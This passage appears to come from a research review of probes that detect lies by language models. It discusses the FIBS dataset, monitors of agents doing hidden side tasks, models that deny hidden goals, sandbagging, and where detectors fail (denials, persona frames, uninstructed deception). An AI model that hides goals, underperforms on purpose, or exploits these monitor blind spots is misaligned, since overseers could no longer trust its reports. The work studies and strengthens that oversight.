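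The models are old, and the study gives no separate results for negated, quoted or hypothetical text. Variety also helps only if it includes cases where the competing labels differ, such as negated statements.

### FIBS: honest and false answers in the same words

Hollinsworth and colleagues applied the idea on a much larger scale in October 2026. Their dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), has 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, including altered summaries, sales negotiations and the party game Werewolf. They used 152,980 of these conversations to train probes in nine open models, the smallest with 2 billion parameters.

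To avoid having to establish what each model believes, they mostly used falsehoods that contradict something in the conversation itself. About three quarters of the examples add a follow-up question to an existing conversation, such as "Did you respond truthfully just now?" The probe then has to judge the answer to that question:

| Original reply | Answer to the follow-up | Is the answer false? |
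|---|---|---|
| Honest | "Yes, I was being straight with you." | No |
| Honest | "No, my response contained inaccuracies." | Yes |
| Deceptive | "Yes, I was being straight with you." | Yes |
| Deceptive | "No, my response contained inaccuracies." | No |

The label is an exclusive-or of the original reply and the answer, so neither determines it alone. The researchers used fixed phrases like these, whose label depends entirely on the context, for 39,250 examples. *Did you lie?* had used a simpler version of the design. Its training data included honest models that denied lying and lying models that either confessed or lied again by denying it, but it excluded false confessions, so a "Yes" always followed a lie.

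Hollinsworth and colleagues often apply a probe by inserting both possible answers in turn and subtracting one score from the other. For a monitor checking a software agent, the question might be "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and the result would be the probe's score after "No." minus its score after "Yes." Anything that shifts both scores equally cancels out, including a constant shift caused by a "not" earlier in the conversation.

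By the exclusive-or argument, if a linear probe still succeeds after the subtraction, the model has probably combined what the agent did with the answer it gave. (The linear version in this study converts scores to probabilities and averages them over layers, so the argument is only approximate there.)

The probes worked well on software agents, some of which had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. In the SHADE-Arena scenarios, the strongest probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, and the best language model that read the agents' actions reached 0.977. In a second environment, BashArena, the probes reached 0.980 and the language model 0.976. Probes with more complex formulas sometimes did better. On Kimi K3, a large open model, the linear probe scored 0.89 in SHADE-Arena and the two most complex probes scored 0.98.

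Performance in SHADE-Arena was still improving at the full dataset size, which seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' finding about data volume. The difference may come from the probes. Liu and colleagues used linear ones, while the most complex FIBS probe has about 7 million weights, so it can learn more from additional examples. The tests were also very different.

The closest test of negation used two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal, though one of them does have it. The probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. At a cut-off chosen on its training data, it caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. Both sets of transcripts consist of denials and have the same structure, so the word "not" can't explain this result. But the models were trained differently, and some other difference between them could explain it.

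A second comparison rules that out by using denials from the same model, some about a goal it has and others about goals it doesn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform on maths. That model may not have represented itself as having the goal. Its AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour.

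For one of the eight models, the result also depended on the frame. This model secretly promotes a fictional company when the system prompt describes the user as a business customer, and behaves normally with free users. It tells both groups that it has no hidden goal. The probe's AUROC was 0.997 for business customers but 0.75 for free users, and it flagged only 2% of the denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. If so, the denial isn't a lie in that context, and the probe may be right not to flag it.

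The rules for labelling FIBS also cover quotation. An accurate report such as "I said X" counts as true even if X is false, and some follow-up questions ask only whether a reply contained a certain word. The training data therefore include claims that the model mentions without asserting. However, the study doesn't report separate scores for quoted text, hypotheticals, or negated versus affirmative sentences.

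### Keeping only the directions that transfer

Another repair restricts which directions in the model's activations the probe can use, without changing the training data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations in role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. They used principal component analysis to find the 100 directions along which the training activations vary most, then looked for a small subset of those directions that would transfer to the other kinds of deception.

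To estimate the best possible result, they added one direction at a time, choosing whichever most improved the AUROC on labelled examples of the new deception. Sets of 8 to 15 directions were enough to come close to a probe trained on the new data. A real monitor wouldn't have those labels, so they also tried a method that doesn't need them:

1. For each direction, collect the eight training examples that score highest on it and the eight that score lowest.
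2. Ask a language model to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere.
3. Repeat the ratings and keep the directions that get the top score both times. The highest score given was 6, and 19 directions qualified.
4. Train the probe on those 19 directions only.

| Test | All directions | 19 directions chosen by description | Directions chosen with test labels |
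|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an insider trade | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The gain on the first test is large, but the second probe still performs poorly. The original probe already scored 0.874 on a third test, which left little room to compare methods.

That third test resembles the confidential tip example. The model has hidden its use of inside information, and a user asks it to confirm that it used none. Yoo and Skapars don't report results by polarity, and their tests don't isolate quoted or hypothetical text.

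Their descriptions of the directions do suggest how denial could mislead a probe. Of the five directions the original probe relied on most, three mainly contrasted denying something with admitting it. That contrast could help in role-play, where a liar often denies what an honest speaker would admit, but a monitor that depended on it would also flag honest denials. Moustafa and colleagues' probes made the opposite mistake, ranking admissions as more deceptive than false denials.

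The selection method doesn't fully remove this cue. The language model gave low ratings to two of the three directions but gave the third the top score of 6. It also gave a 6 to two directions that contrast denial with giving details. Denial can be part of deception, so a description alone can't show whether a direction will misclassify honest denials as lies.

### A crossed test set, reported cell by cell

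A better test would include every combination of truth, polarity and frame. For the trading example, researchers could prepare two versions of a transcript, one in which the model used the tip and one in which it did not, and add the same replies to both. In the table, the memos contain what the model reports.

| Reply | The model used the tip | The model did not use the tip |
|---|---|---|
| "I used the tip." | Honest | Lie |
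| "I did not use the tip." | Lie | Honest |
| "The first memo says that I used the tip." | Honest | Honest |
| "The second memo says that I did not use the tip." | Honest | Honest |
| "Suppose that I used the tip." | No claim | No claim |
| "Suppose that I did not use the tip." | No claim | No claim |

Each row has the same wording in both columns, so a probe can't separate the columns by the reply's words alone. The top two rows each need their own AUROC. A probe that detects lies should score close to 1 on both. One that ignores "not" would score 1 on the first row and 0 on the second, and one that detects only the wording of a denial would score 0.5 on both.

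The other rows contain no lies, so AUROC doesn't apply to them. For these, researchers should report the monitor's false-alarm rate at the cut-off it would use in practice. They could also add memos that contradict what the model reports, which would make the report a lie. Fiction and role-play would add two rows each.

Each cell needs enough examples to measure a low false-alarm rate. If a monitor flags none of 300 independent honest examples, researchers can be about 95% confident that its false-alarm rate in that cell is below 1%. Twelve cells would require 3,600 examples, far fewer than FIBS contains. The examples should cover many topics and wordings, since 300 near-copies of one sentence would be weak evidence of how the monitor performs on other text.

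Parts of this design already exist. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* crosses truth with frame by placing true and false answers after the same persona prompt. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) uses pairs of statements with matching and opposing polarity to measure whether CCS probes stay consistent. Neither crosses all three factors, and none of the repairs described here has results reported this way.

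*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reported results separately for deceptive replies the model had been instructed to give and those it gave without such an instruction. The detectors' AUROCs were 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed deception but only 0.53 to 0.72 for uninstructed deception. A pooled figure could have hidden this weakness, because it would have depended mostly on how many examples of each kind the test contained.
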